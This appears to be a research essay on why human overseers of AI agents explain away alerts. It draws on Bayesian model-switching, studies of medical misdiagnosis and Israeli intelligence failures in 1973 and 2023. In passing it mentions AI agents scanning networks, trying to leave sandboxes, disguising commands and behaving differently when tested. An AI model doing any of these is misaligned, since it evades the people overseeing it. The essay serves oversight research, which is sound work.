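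However, a low probability is not by itself evidence against an explanation. Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein (2023), in *Channeled Attention and Stable Errors*, note that any particular sequence of 1,000 fair coin tosses has a probability of 1 in 2^1000, yet nobody stops believing a coin is fair just because they saw one of these sequences. A thousand heads in a row is as likely as any other sequence if the coin is fair, but it is suspicious because it would be far more likely if the coin were biased toward heads.

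Choosing which alerts to count after seeing the logs causes the same problem. Suppose the tool looks for 40 kinds of traffic, each with the likelihoods given above, and the engineer sees in the morning that three of them set off alerts. The probability that those particular three would do so is still 1 in 8,900, but the probability that at least three of the 40 would is about 29%, which is nothing to worry about. The engineer therefore needs to decide before looking which alerts to count, over what period, and how many would be too many.

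The explanation should also face a test it would probably fail if it were wrong in the way that matters. The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls this severity. Checking that the package server still responds is not a severe test of the fault theory, because the server would probably respond whether the cause was a fault or an agent. Checking whether the alerts coincide with the agent's own commands is a much better test.

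Failing a good test shows that some assumption in the model is wrong, but not which one. If one fault tends to cause several alerts, three in a row are not rare, and the engineer was wrong about faults. A probability of 1 in 8,900 is a reason to look further, but it doesn't mean there is an 8,899-in-8,900 chance that the agent is responsible.

### Leaving room for something else

An engineer might try to avoid the problem by reserving some probability, say 1%, for "something else". To update that figure, the engineer has to estimate how likely an alert would be under a cause that nobody has thought of. If that likelihood is 0.05, the same as for a fault, "something else" stays at about 1% after three alerts. If it is 0.5, "something else" rises to 92%. "Something else" becomes more probable than a fault once the likelihood exceeds roughly 0.22, and the engineer has no good way of telling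 whether the likelihood for an unknown cause is above or below that value.

Gelman and Shalizi reject the idea that this is a small technical matter. They write that even if someone could calculate the likelihood under "none of the above", including it would generally change the results substantially. Reserving some probability for an unlisted cause is still useful, because an engineer who writes down "something else: 1%" has admitted that the list may be incomplete. The engineer can then add a predictive check, and look for another cause if the evidence is very unlikely under every named one.

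Bayes' rule doesn't determine how much probability a newly discovered explanation should get. One proposal, reverse Bayesianism, keeps the relative odds of the old explanations unchanged but also leaves open how large a share the new one should receive. An engineer who considered a fault nine times as likely as an intruder, and then thought of agent action for the first time, would keep that ratio and lower both probabilities to make room for the agent. Becker and colleagues tested the proposal in an experiment with unforeseen events and found that participants did not systematically depart from it when the new situation still contained elements of the old one.

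Overseers may also gradually stop allowing for explanations they haven't thought of. *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (Lanzani, 2025) models a person who acts cautiously because they fear that the true explanation is missing from those they are considering. This fear weakens when the current explanations account well for past observations. Months of ordinary faults could therefore make an overseer less cautious, even if a much more capable agent arrives the next month.

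### When to give up a model

In *Modeling the Change of Paradigm* (2012), the economist Pietro Ortoleva proposed a rule for abandoning a model after a great surprise. A person assigns a probability to each of several models and begins by using only the most probable. When news arrives, they check how likely it was under that model. If the news was likely enough to pass a set threshold, they keep the model and apply Bayes' rule. Otherwise they update the probability of every model and adopt whichever is now most probable. Ortoleva's 2010 draft gives the example of an investor who, after a financial crisis, questions the economic model that made the crisis seem unlikely.

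Suppose the engineer gives 99% probability to a working model in which the only possible explanations are a fault and an intruder. The other 1% goes to a reserve model with a 60% chance of a fault, 10% of an intruder and 30% of agent action. Three alerts have a probability of 1 in 8,900 under the working model, which is below the threshold of 1 in 1,000, so the engineer reconsiders which model to use. The alerts had a probability of about 4% under the reserve model, which makes that model the more probable one, at 77%. The engineer adopts it and becomes 99.8% sure that the agent is responsible. Someone who gave weight to both models would have been 77% sure. Ortoleva meant the rule to allow such overreactions, because there is a good deal of evidence that people overreact to dramatic, unexpected news.

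Ortoleva's rule covers a single arrival of news, so the engineer can easily keep it from triggering by handling alerts one at a time. Individually, the three alerts had probabilities of 4.6%, 4.9% and 5.0% under the working model, all far above the threshold. An engineer who closes each alert before the next one arrives would never question the model, although the three together were a 1-in-8,900 event.

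The rule also fails if the reserve model is out of date. With a likelihood of 0.005 for agent action, the reserve model makes the three alerts even less likely than the working model does. The engineer notices that the working model fits poorly, goes back to the collection and picks the same model again.

Abandoning a model in this way violates Bayes' rule, which leaves a person open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that is sure to lose them money. Weinstein (2012), in *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing*, shows that the possible losses are small if such changes are rare. By this standard, an overseer who drops a model once or twice a year after a real shock risks little.

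### How wrong models survive

In *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts* (Ba, 2021), a person compares their current model with a rival and switches only if the data are more probable under the rival by a ratio set in advance. Suppose the engineer requires a ratio of 20, and the rival model is that the agent did it. The ratio is about 11 after one alert and 111 after two, so the engineer switches at the second. With the outdated likelihood of 0.005, the ratio falls with every alert, and the engineer never switches.

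People can nevertheless hold a wrong model forever, even when they have unlimited data and consider the correct model as an alternative. Ba shows that a wrong model has some chance of lasting against every possible rival only if it can lead people to settle into behavior that produces exactly the data they expect. For example, investors who are extremely pessimistic about the stock market stay out of it and never see evidence that they are wrong, whereas extremely optimistic investors buy shares and learn of their mistake.

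The engineer's model in the three-alert example would not last in this way, because alerts come ten times as often as a fault would produce them. An engineer who doubts that agents can leave a sandbox, and so never looks for signs that one has, is less likely to discover the mistake. The opposite error can also last, because an overseer who stops every suspicious run never learns how many would have been harmless.

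A wrong model also needs firm starting beliefs to survive every rival. Ba shows that if the starting belief is spread more widely, some rival would always make the person give up the model. A later version of Ba's paper adds that simple wrong models held with firm beliefs can outlast complicated correct ones. "It's always the installer" is a simple model held with a firm belief. Considering more rivals doesn't fully solve the problem, because if there is no limit on their number, one will fit the data by chance and can displace even the true model. Ba's solution is to limit the number of rivals and demand stronger evidence when there are more of them.

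Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues describe people who have the data available but don't look at it. People pay attention only to what their current model makes relevant, and the evidence against the model is often elsewhere. In their example, someone takes a useless cold medicine and is sure that colds last a long time without it. They carefully track how fast they recover with the medicine but see no reason to track untreated colds, so they never learn that those end just as quickly.

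An engineer who believes in a network fault will study the network. The agent's commands and chain of thought will seem irrelevant, though they are the records most likely to contradict the engineer's theory. The engineer can make this error even with complete data and correct calculations. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues assume that people can freely look up any past data they consider useful, and still find that the mistakes persist.

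Their analysis suggests that people who leave out something important tend to stay wrong, while people who draw too many distinctions tend to notice their mistake because they keep collecting data that could correct it. Using a single category such as "reward hacking" for everything from opening an answer file to a break-in is therefore a mistake likely to last. They also show how a newcomer may catch an error that experts miss, since someone who doesn't know the usual answer has to look at more of the data. Handing a question to an algorithm has the opposite effect. If the engineer tells an automated monitor to report only which network component failed, nobody may ever see that this was the wrong question.

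### What the mathematics cannot show about real overseers

The probabilities in the engineer's example are invented. They show that outdated beliefs about AI can make a careful person more confident in a wrong explanation, but they don't measure how often this happens. Few overseers put numbers on their explanations, and people often give base rates less weight than Bayes' rule requires, so a real engineer might give up the fault theory sooner than the engineer in the example.

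Researchers dispute whether people reason in a Bayesian way at all. Gershman calls it an open empirical question whether people resist evidence rationally, and adds that many of the same findings could come from people believing what they want to believe. Mandelbaum argues that belief change looks more like a psychological immune system, which protects beliefs from threats, than an approximation to Bayes' rule. If Mandelbaum is right, correcting an overseer's likelihoods might do little, because the overseer would find another reason to keep the explanation.

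An incident log can't show why an overseer explained away an alert. The entry "network fault, closed" could come from someone who never considered the agent, who considered it but misjudged its abilities, who distrusted the monitor, or who was tired. To tell these apart, a researcher would need to know how likely the overseer thought such an alert would be if the agent were responsible, preferably from an estimate made before the alert. None of the published incident records contains such an estimate.

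The simplest version of the mathematics clearly doesn't apply to one important case, the June 27 network scan. OpenAI's responders traced the scan to agents the same day, so a wrong likelihood could only have affected what they expected those agents to do next.

Bayes' rule alone also isn't enough for an overseer to decide what to do. An engineer who puts the chance of deliberate agent action at only 1.5% may still be right to stop the run, because the decision also depends on how harmful a miss or a false alarm would be.

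## What do studies of medical diagnosis show?

Physicians face a version of the overseer's problem every day. Most coughs and chest pains are harmless, but a few are early signs of something deadly, and the two can look alike at first. A test, return visit or autopsy often reveals the correct diagnosis later, so researchers can compare it with the physician's conclusion. They can also write cases with known answers and watch physicians work through them, which nobody seems to have done with AI overseers.

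*Possible Probable Sure Wrong*, from AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, says typical estimates are that 10 to 15% of diagnoses are wrong. It also warns that reviewers who know how a case ended are prone to hindsight bias, which is equally a problem for anyone reviewing the Hugging Face breach.

### A patient labeled with heart failure

Mull and colleagues (2015) describe one such case in *An elderly woman with ‘heart failure’*. A resident physician in an emergency department ordered a heart failure drug for a woman and handed her over to the night resident as a patient whose heart failure had worsened. She actually had tuberculosis. According to a letter about the case, *Cognitive bias and diagnostic error* (2016), she died of tuberculosis, complicated by a blood clot in the lungs.

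Anchoring means giving an early piece of information too much weight in later judgments. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* lists a triage label, a preliminary test result and a colleague's first impression as typical anchors. In this case the anchor was the label "heart failure" in the handover. Premature closure would mean that the night resident stopped looking for other causes because heart failure seemed to explain the symptoms. The two often occur together, but a physician can anchor on a diagnosis and still order tests for others, or settle too soon on a diagnosis that came up late.

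A bad outcome in a single case isn't enough to identify the error that caused it. Mull and colleagues list nine common types of cognitive error, and several would fit a case in which one physician passed a diagnostic label on to the next.

### How often physicians stop too early

Graber, Franklin and Gordon (2005), in *Diagnostic error in internal medicine*, analyzed 100 diagnostic errors found through autopsies, quality reviews and voluntary reports. Ninety of the errors caused injury, including 33 deaths. The researchers read the records and, when possible, interviewed the physicians. The most common single cause was premature closure, which means failing to consider reasonable alternatives after reaching an initial diagnosis. Faulty or inadequate knowledge was uncommon.

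They also found problems with the system, such as poor communication or inefficient procedures, in 65 of the 100 cases, and problems with the physician's thinking in 74. Only seven cases involved neither, so 46 must have involved both. Apart from those seven, the average case had about six contributing factors. If AI incidents are similar, outdated beliefs and poor communication may both have led OpenAI's staff to underrate the warnings.

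These figures come only from cases that went wrong. A physician who recognizes an ordinary cold within a minute has also stopped considering alternatives, but that doesn't count as premature closure. Without a comparison group of correct diagnoses, the study can't show how often stopping early leads to an error rather than a quick, correct answer.

A more recent study, *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, started with ordinary patients instead of known mistakes. Two clinicians reviewed the records of 347 people admitted to five Swiss hospitals in 2022 and found at least one diagnostic error in 52 of them (15%). In 40 of those 52 cases, the treating physicians had failed to consider the correct diagnosis. These physicians were like the engineer whose list of explanations leaves out the agent, although written records can't show every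 possibility a physician considered.

The reason a misleading detail causes errors has been less clear. It might make people stop early and so spend less time on the case, or it might give them a rival diagnosis to weigh and so make them spend more. Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, tested this by giving 58 fourth-year medical students 12 written cases. Some cases had a distracting finding at the beginning, some had one at the end, and some had none. The researchers concluded that premature closure, or stopping early, was responsible. Practicing physicians may behave differently from students.

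### Reading neutral evidence as support

Physicians who keep looking may still interpret what they find in favor of their first diagnosis. Kostopoulou, Russo and colleagues (2012), in *Information distortion in physicians' diagnostic judgments*, gave 102 physicians three written cases, each with two competing diagnoses. The first details favored one diagnosis. The physicians then rated a series of details that favored neither. A control group of 36 physicians rated the same details in random order, outside any case, to provide an unbiased baseline.

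Physicians in the main group rated the neutral details as supporting the diagnosis they already favored, and more confident physicians did this more. In the third case, the researchers added details that pointed the other way. Of the physicians who had leaned toward the first diagnosis, 56% kept it.

This mistake differs from the ones in the example of the three alerts, where the engineer had a wrong likelihood from the start. Here, the favored explanation changes the likelihoods a person assigns as the evidence comes in. Suppose an engineer is 60% sure of a network fault and reads five log entries, each equally likely under a fault and under agent action. The entries should leave that confidence unchanged, but if the engineer treats each as 1.3 times as likely under a fault, it rises to about 85%.

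Some of the physicians' behavior may have been reasonable, since a symptom's meaning can depend on what accompanies it, and the control group saw each detail without that context. The effect was modest. Family physicians showed some of the lowest distortion that researchers had reported for any group, and those with more than ten years in practice distorted less than those with less experience (1.04 against 1.78 on the study's scale). The physicians couldn't choose what to look up, so the study didn't capture errors that come from searching in the wrong place.

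In *Information search and information distortion in the diagnosis of an ambiguous presentation*, Kostopoulou, Mousoulis and Delaney gave 84 family physicians a case and traced what they looked up. Some features suggested a heart problem, others suggested a muscle or bone problem, and one was ambiguous. The task resembles an overseer's choice between a benign explanation and a dangerous one. Because the heart problem could kill, the physicians should have considered it even if they thought it less likely. Forty-seven of them, or 56%, gave only the harmless diagnosis.

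### What a few words at triage changed

The best large-scale evidence on anchoring comes from *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making* (Ly, Shekelle and Song, 2023), which examined 108,019 visits made between 2011 and 2018 to emergency departments run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Every patient had a history of heart failure and arrived short of breath. Heart failure can cause breathlessness, but so can a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs.

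A triage nurse recorded the reason for each visit before the physician saw the patient. The note mentioned heart failure in 4.1% of visits. The researchers compared these visits with others to the same physician and adjusted for the patient's age, recent surgery, heart rate and other factors.

| Adjusted result | Note mentioned heart failure | Note did not |
|---|---|---|
| Physician tested for a clot | 8.8% | 13.4% |
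| Average time to that test, if done | 90 minutes | 75 minutes |
| Physician ordered a common heart failure test | 78.0% | 71.1% |
| Clot diagnosed during the visit | 0.08% | 0.23% |
| Clot diagnosed within 30 days | 1.2% | 1.1% |

Physicians were about a third less likely to test for a clot when the note mentioned heart failure. They apparently treated the mention as evidence against a clot, but about the same share of patients turned out to have one within 30 days whether or not the note mentioned heart failure.

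The figures for diagnoses are less certain than those for testing. About 4,400 notes mentioned heart failure, and before adjustment only 0.05% of those patients, or about two people, received a clot diagnosis during the visit. The 30-day rates could also differ by up to about a third of a percentage point. The nurse might have known something that wasn't in the record, or the patients might have told the physician that their heart failure had worsened. In *Anchoring to a Diagnosis?—Reply*, Ly and Song agreed with two critics that controlled experiments would be useful.

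Ly and colleagues suggest giving physicians the patient's signs and symptoms instead of a specific diagnosis. An AI company could similarly write alerts that describe what happened, such as "300 machines contacted in one minute", instead of giving an explanation before anyone has investigated, such as "package installer retrying". Putting the name of a hacking test at the top of an alert could also suggest an explanation too early.

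### Confidence barely falls when accuracy does

An engineer who feels sure of a benign explanation has little reason to check it, so it matters whether confidence is a good guide to accuracy. In one experiment, 118 general internists from across the United States diagnosed two easier and two harder written cases. They received the information in four stages, from the patient's history to the definitive test, and after each stage they gave their diagnoses and rated their confidence from 0 to 10.

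The physicians were right in 55.3% of the easier cases and 5.8% of the harder ones. Their accuracy was about 90% lower in the harder cases, but their average confidence was only 11% lower (6.4, compared with 7.2). More confident physicians also asked for fewer additional tests, so they were less likely to discover a mistake. The physicians seemed to notice some of the difficulty, since they asked for more reference materials in the harder cases.

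Other studies mostly agree. Aiyer, Higham and Yeung, in *Confidence and Certainty in Medical Diagnoses within Acute Healthcare*, reviewed 77 experiments and surveys, 33 of which analyzed how well physicians' confidence matched their accuracy. Confidence often matched accuracy poorly, whatever the physicians' experience. Some groups, especially trainees, were underconfident. The reviewers didn't grade the quality of the studies, most of which used written cases instead of real patients.

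Aiyer and colleagues argue that a physician's accuracy depends more on medical knowledge and the quality of the information gathered, while confidence depends more on years of experience and the quantity of information. In one study, patient details with no diagnostic value still raised confidence. If overseers are similar, a veteran engineer with outdated knowledge and very long logs could be unusually confident and unusually likely to be wrong. A company that escalates an alert only when the engineer feels unsure would then miss some of its worst errors.

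They also note that physicians who hear nothing more about a patient may act as if they had received good news. An engineer who closes an alert and hears nothing more about it may likewise count the decision as a success.

### When medical knowledge goes out of date

Medical knowledge changes during a physician's career, so researchers can look directly for the effects of outdated knowledge. *The Relationship between Clinical Experience and Quality of Health Care* (Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai, 2005) reviewed 62 evaluations that compared physicians' performance with their age or years in practice. In 32 (52%), older or more experienced physicians did worse on every measure. In another 13, they did worse on some measures and no differently on the rest. Only one found that they did better on every measure.

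All 12 evaluations of what physicians knew found that those with more years in practice knew less. In a survey of 1,211 physicians about treatments for heart attacks, those 40 and over were less likely to believe in treatments that trials had shown to save lives, and more likely to believe in once-standard treatments that trials had discredited, such as giving lidocaine as a precaution.

Three of the 12 studies concerned HIV. These are a closer parallel to AI because many of the physicians had trained before anyone had described the disease. In the largest, a survey of 1,271 general practitioners published in 1989, those who had graduated longer ago tended to know less about HIV and AIDS. Even though the disease was new, recent graduates had learned about it sooner or better.

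These studies compared different physicians at one time instead of following the same physicians as they aged, and some relied on volunteers. Later research on the quality of care is also much more mixed. *Physicians' clinical experience and its association with healthcare quality* (2021) covered 63 evaluations published from 2004 to 2020. Experience was linked to at least partly better care in 43% of them, to at least partly worse care in 22%, and to no difference in 35%. The benefit was clearest for safety in surgery.

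Heybati, Jacox and colleagues (2026), in *Physician Age and Patient Outcomes*, found a similar split in 17 studies covering more than seven million patients. Older surgeons' patients were generally less likely to die, while in medical care there was some evidence of lower mortality among younger physicians' patients. Only three studies covered medical care, and the reviewers rated every study as having at least a moderate risk of bias. The split may exist because a surgeon's manual skill stays useful longer than a physician's knowledge of the best drug.

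These later reviews undermine the idea that long-serving physicians give worse care in general. But they covered care and its outcomes, so they don't overturn the 12 results about knowledge. By analogy, an experienced overseer may be very good at keeping calm, preserving evidence and isolating a machine, and still be wrong about what the agent on it can do.

### A testing rule that kept its assumption alive

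The first US criteria for COVID-19 testing show that a rule can keep an outdated assumption in use even after the people applying the rule have begun to doubt that assumption. In early 2020, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) generally reserved tests for people with symptoms who had recently traveled to China or been in close contact with a known case. A patient infected in the US by someone who had not been diagnosed did not qualify.

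This was a reasonable way to find cases while the virus was arriving with travelers. But it also made local spread hard to discover, because the people whose tests would have revealed it couldn't get tested. The lack of confirmed local cases could then look like evidence that the virus was not spreading locally.

On February 19, a patient with no known exposure arrived at UC Davis Medical Center in California. According to the hospital, its staff asked for a test, but the patient did not fit the criteria, and CDC did not order one until four days later. The result came back positive on February 26, and within days CDC widened the criteria to include severely ill patients with no known exposure. In April, Santa Clara County announced that tests on autopsy samples had identified two earlier deaths, on February 6 and 17. The county noted that the criteria had restricted testing to people with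 a known travel history.

The staff at UC Davis suspected COVID-19 and asked for the test, so they did not explain anything away. Tests were scarce, partly because CDC's first kits were faulty, so the narrow criteria were also a way to ration them. The criteria therefore do not prove that CDC believed the virus was absent. Some of this was accepting a risk, in the sense used earlier.

An AI company could easily write a rule with the same flaw, such as investigating possible attacks on outsiders only when an agent has permission to use the internet. That rule would have excluded the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Over time, the absence of confirmed attacks by isolated agents would make the rule look well founded.

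### Is the problem biased thinking or missing knowledge?

Researchers disagree about why physicians make these errors. According to *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning*, the emergency physician Pat Croskerry attributes a considerable share of them to "cognitive dispositions to respond", which are habits of thought, such as anchoring, that mislead people even when they know enough to get the answer right. In *Checklists to Reduce Diagnostic Errors*, Ely, Graber and Croskerry write that diagnostic errors can often be traced to biases and failed mental shortcuts.

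In *The Causes of Errors in Clinical Reasoning*, Norman, Monteiro and colleagues (2017) accept that experimenters can induce biases, particularly availability bias, the tendency to judge something more likely because it comes easily to mind. But they argue that nobody has established how much such biases contribute to real errors. According to their review, teaching people to recognize biases does not reduce errors, while helping them reorganize what they know has small but consistent benefits.

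Reviews of past errors haven't settled how often faulty knowledge is to blame. Graber and colleagues rarely found it, but in *Missed and delayed diagnoses in the ambulatory setting*, reviewers of malpractice claims blamed failures of judgment for 79% of 181 errors and failures of knowledge for 48%. The two studies drew on different kinds of cases, and the malpractice reviewers knew how the lawsuits had ended. The most common problem in the Swiss hospitals is also hard to classify, because a physician who never considered the right diagnosis may not have known enough about it, or may have known and not thought of it.

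*Teaching Critical Thinking* (2019), which disagrees with Norman and colleagues, points out that physicians usually reason quickly about clinical cases, rarely document their reasoning, and may not be aware of the steps themselves. Incident logs at AI companies likewise rarely record the reasoning behind an overseer's explanation.

*Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias* reports an experiment with 62 internal medicine residents in the Netherlands, which suggests that the two explanations are connected. The researchers showed the residents cases of certain diseases, then gave them similar-looking cases with different causes. They also tested whether the residents knew the features that distinguish the look-alike diseases. Residents with more of this knowledge made an average of 0.35 biased diagnoses out of a possible four, compared with 0.97 for those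 with less. The researchers did not assign this knowledge at random, so the residents who had more of it may also have differed in other ways.

The two views suggest different remedies for overseers. If Croskerry is right, an engineer who has read every recent report on AI agents could still conclude too quickly that a faulty setting is the cause, so the company needs a way to interrupt the engineer's thinking. If Norman is right, better knowledge would help more than a warning about anchoring. A general announcement that agents have become more capable would not be enough, because the engineer needs to know what distinguishes similar explanations, for instance that a broken installer tends to retry one address while a scan tries many.

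Old knowledge fits neither view neatly, because the engineer isn't simply ignorant and may know a distinguishing feature that used to work. If last year's agents could only search a network clumsily, an orderly search was good evidence of a human intruder. Once agents can search in an orderly way, the same feature leads engineers to blame a human for an agent's search, and those who learned it best are the most likely to be misled. Teaching them something new isn't enough unless they also stop relying on the old feature. Some older physicians similarly still believed in lidocaine after trials had discredited it.

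If OpenAI's responders misjudged the June 27 scan, they may have expected too little of the agents, which would support Norman's emphasis, or stopped looking for an explanation once they had a familiar name for the behavior, which would support Croskerry's.

### Where the comparison fails

Most diseases change slowly, so a physician who learned to recognize a lung clot ten years ago can still rely on most of what they learned. COVID-19 was an exception, and the assumption behind the testing criteria became outdated within weeks. METR's figures imply that a year-old picture of AI software abilities is off by a factor of about ten. Studies of physicians probably understate how much an old picture matters for AI, since most of the diseases in them had hardly changed.

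Unlike a clot, an agent can also adapt to the people examining it. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face disguised their commands, and an agent may behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. A physician can order a scan that detects most clots regardless of what the patient or the triage nurse believes. Overseers can read logs and chains of thought, but the agent itself produces much of that material.

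Physicians can also draw on base rates. Ly and colleagues had more than 100,000 visits to count, so they could report that about 1.1% of breathless patients with heart failure received a clot diagnosis within 30 days. But physicians may not use such figures well. In a survey described in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis before and after Testing* (2021), practitioners overestimated the probability of disease before testing in every scenario. That error leads to false alarms and unnecessary treatment, so practitioners don't always lean toward the harmless explanation.

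No comparable figure exists for how often an unexplained network scan turns out to be an agent trying to leave its sandbox. To estimate one, a company would have to investigate a sample of closed alerts until it was sure what caused each one. If it took a year to collect enough cases, many would involve agents the company no longer used.

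## What do intelligence failures show?

Intelligence officers have a harder job than physicians in one respect, because their opponents can hide their actions and change their plans. In 1973 and again in 2023, Israeli officers saw signs of a coming attack and explained them away, partly because they thought the attacker was too weak to attempt it. In 2002, American analysts made the opposite mistake when they took a lack of evidence for weapons in Iraq as a sign that they were being hidden.

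### Israel in 1973: the Concept

Egypt and Syria launched a surprise attack on Israel on Yom Kippur, October 6, 1973. The Agranat Commission (1974), Israel's official inquiry, blamed the surprise mainly on military intelligence and its "obdurate adherence" to a belief known as the Concept. According to the Concept, Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep inside Israel and paralyze the Israeli air force, and Syria would launch an all-out attack only together with Egypt. An officer who believed this could judge the risk of war on either front largely by watching Egypt's air force.

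The Concept made sense as long as Egypt meant to reconquer the whole Sinai Peninsula, which Israel had captured in 1967. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, knew that his army could not do that. According to The Algemeiner's *The Yom Kippur War* (2020), he dropped the idea of an all-out offensive and decided that his forces would only cross the Suez Canal and hold ground close to it, where anti-aircraft missiles could protect them. Sadat made this choice in October 1972, so the Concept was about a year out of date when the war began.

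The Israelis were roughly right about the strength of Egypt's air force but wrong about what Egypt would attempt with the forces it had. A new count of Egypt's aircraft would only have made them more confident. An AI company could make the same mistake even with current test results. If tests show that an agent can't break out of its sandbox by force, the company still learns little about what the agent might do in pursuit of a smaller goal, such as getting a place to leave messages.

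Signs of war accumulated for about two weeks. On September 24, Israel's northern commander told the General Staff that he might get too little warning of a Syrian attack, according to extracts from the commission's report in *Israel: What Went Wrong on October 6?* On October 1 and 3, a lieutenant in Southern Command gave his commanding officer papers pointing to Egyptian war preparations, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *The Agranat Commission*. Military intelligence decided that Syrian forces were deployed for defense and that Egyptian forces were holding an exercise, as in earlier years. Egypt had announced one for October 1 to 7.

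The exercise theory explained why Egyptian troops were at the canal, but not why there were so many. The commission noted that the deployment was unprecedented in size, while the officers were comparing it with past exercises. When an explanation fits the kind of event well, people can fail to check whether it also fits the scale.

On October 5, the day before the war, military intelligence circulated a review that listed many warning indicators but concluded that war was unlikely, because Egypt had not changed its view of the balance of forces. By then, five of the six senior analysts responsible for Egypt and Syria thought war was certain or highly likely, but the generals and ministers who read the review didn't know this. At about 4:30 the next morning, after fresh intelligence, the director of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, reported that war would begin that day. He expected it at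 6 p.m., but it began four hours earlier.

A second assumption, that warning would come in time, made the first more dangerous. Zeira had assured the army that he could give it enough warning to call up its reserves, and the commission found no grounds for this promise. Prime Minister Golda Meir and Defense Minister Moshe Dayan also trusted a set of secret eavesdropping devices in Egypt to warn them. The Wilson Quarterly (2014), summarizing the historian Uri Bar-Joseph, reports that the devices were switched off. Egypt had obtained one some months earlier, so officials had restricted their use and given Zeira sole authority to turn them on. Meir and Dayan didn't know this and would have found silence from the devices reassuring. An overseer makes the same error by treating a night without alerts as reassuring when nobody is monitoring the run.

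The evidence suggests that intelligence officers held the Concept rigidly, though some writers think the commission made too much of it. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel’s Surprise in the 1973 War* argues that the officers held flexible working assumptions, and that these were neither groupthink nor dogma. Every agency does need such assumptions to interpret something like a troop movement. But although the head of research, Arye Shalev, told the commission that he had reassessed the Concept from time to time, his department's documents never departed from it. Keinon's *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning* also describes an intelligence officer who received a reprimand for predicting a Syrian attack, which would be unusual if the officer's superiors held their assumptions flexibly.

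### October 7, 2023: a plan that seemed too ambitious

Fifty years later, Hamas, the armed group that ruled Gaza, attacked southern Israel. Israel already had the group's written invasion plan, which Israeli officers called "Jericho Wall". The plan called for rockets, drones to disable the cameras and automatic guns on the border, and large numbers of gunmen arriving by paraglider, by motorcycle and on foot. Israeli experts judged that an attack on that scale was beyond Hamas's capabilities, according to a New York Times story that 21st Century Chronicle reproduced.

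The table follows the plan through the Israeli system. It draws mainly on Ynetnews' *'Jericho Wall'* and a Michigan Public (2025) report about an inquiry by Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security agency.

| Date | What Israeli officials had | What they made of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | An early version of the plan | Shin Bet did not consider it a realistic threat |
| May 2022 | A detailed, more operational version | The military's Operations Directorate discussed it twice that year and sent no extra forces |
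| November 2022 | One page on a large above-ground assault, in a Southern Command document of about 60 pages | The document called it a "raid", not an invasion |
| July 2023 | An analyst's warning that a Hamas exercise matched the plan | A colonel advised waiting |
| September 2023 | A review by "red teams", groups assigned to challenge the usual assumptions | They largely agreed that Hamas did not want to escalate |

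The July warning came from an analyst in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications. She had noticed that the exercise closely followed the plan, down to the Quran quotation at the top of the document. She also said that Hamas's military capabilities were more advanced than people believed, according to The Week's *Israel reportedly had actual Hamas attack plan a year before Oct. 7*. The colonel called the scenario "totally imaginative". The Jerusalem Post's *Israel had detailed Hamas attack plans a year ago, dismissed them* reports that one of the colleagues who supported her brought up 1973 and warned that history might repeat itself. In late September or early October, a Unit 8200 sergeant known as "V.", possibly the same analyst, wrote that the plan was no longer only on paper. A lieutenant colonel responded to V.'s warnings with "It sounds imaginary to me", according to IDA, an American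 defense research institute.

These messages are better evidence than anything in the AI incident records. Their writers stated a capability assumption before the outcome, in direct response to someone who had presented evidence against it. The assumption was also badly wrong. The worst case Southern Command had prepared for was several dozen attackers crossing at six to eight points. The military found that about 5,500 attackers came through 114 breaches in the fence on October 7 (JNS, *IDF presents internal probes of Oct 7 failures*). That was at least 14 times as many crossing points and roughly 100 times as many attackers as in the worst-case scenario.

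Officers had other reasons for setting the plan aside. Most of those who discussed it saw it as a guide for building up Hamas's forces over the years, and believed that Hamas's leader, Yahya Sinwar, was being pragmatic. The General Staff worried more about Hamas's rockets, which had been the main problem in earlier fighting. Herzi Halevi, who became chief of staff in January 2023, says he didn't hear of Jericho Wall until after the attack. Some senior officers who read it in the year before the attack didn't know how long Hamas had been working on it, because they didn't know that its core dated from 2018. As at OpenAI, a wrong picture of the opponent and a failure to pass on information happened together, and each would have made the other harder to notice.

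### The last night

On the night of October 6, military intelligence and Southern Command received at least five warning signs, including the activation of dozens of Israeli SIM cards in Gaza and suspicious movements by Hamas's rocket units. Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* describes what the military's own inquiry found in February 2025. Officials had a plausible explanation for each sign, usually that something similar had happened before. They also thought Hamas might be nervous, because leaks from a cabinet meeting the week before had suggested Israel was considering killing the group's leaders. Southern Command planned more aerial surveillance for the next day, but nobody raised the alert level of the 671 soldiers on the border.

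Taken alone, the SIM cards could reasonably be explained away. About 45 had come on, but a similar number had come on a year earlier without an attack, which was good evidence that SIM cards alone didn't mean war. But the officers had five signs, and a separate precedent for each is much weaker reassurance than a night on which all five appeared and no attack followed. They judged each sign separately, much like the engineer who closes each alert before the next one arrives.

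Shin Bet circulated an alert at 3:03 a.m., about three and a half hours before the attack. At about the same time, Southern Command's chief, Yaron Finkelman, was assessing the situation. In July 2022 he had told a General Staff meeting that Hamas could surprise Israel in only two ways, by disguising its preparations as a drill or by leading Israel to mistake its heightened readiness for fear of an Israeli attack. According to reporting by Ronen Bergman, recounted by Ynetnews, Finkelman made both mistakes that night. If the report is accurate, his own earlier warning did not help him recognize them.

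The military found "a rigid mindset" that night rather than negligence. An institution investigating itself might prefer that finding because it blames no one in particular. An outside panel under a retired general, Sami Turgeman, later reviewed 25 of the military's inquiries and interviewed 80 officials. The panel agreed that the surprise did not come from a lack of information, according to JNS's *Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness*. Israel National News lists the six causes the panel identified, including a mistaken perception of Hamas, a failure to engage with Jericho Wall, and poor decisions on the night itself. Neither inquiry covered the political leadership, and Yonatan (2026), in *Netanyahu promised answers after Oct. 7*, reported in October 2026 that Israel still had no state commission, so the record covers the officers' reasoning far better than the ministers'.

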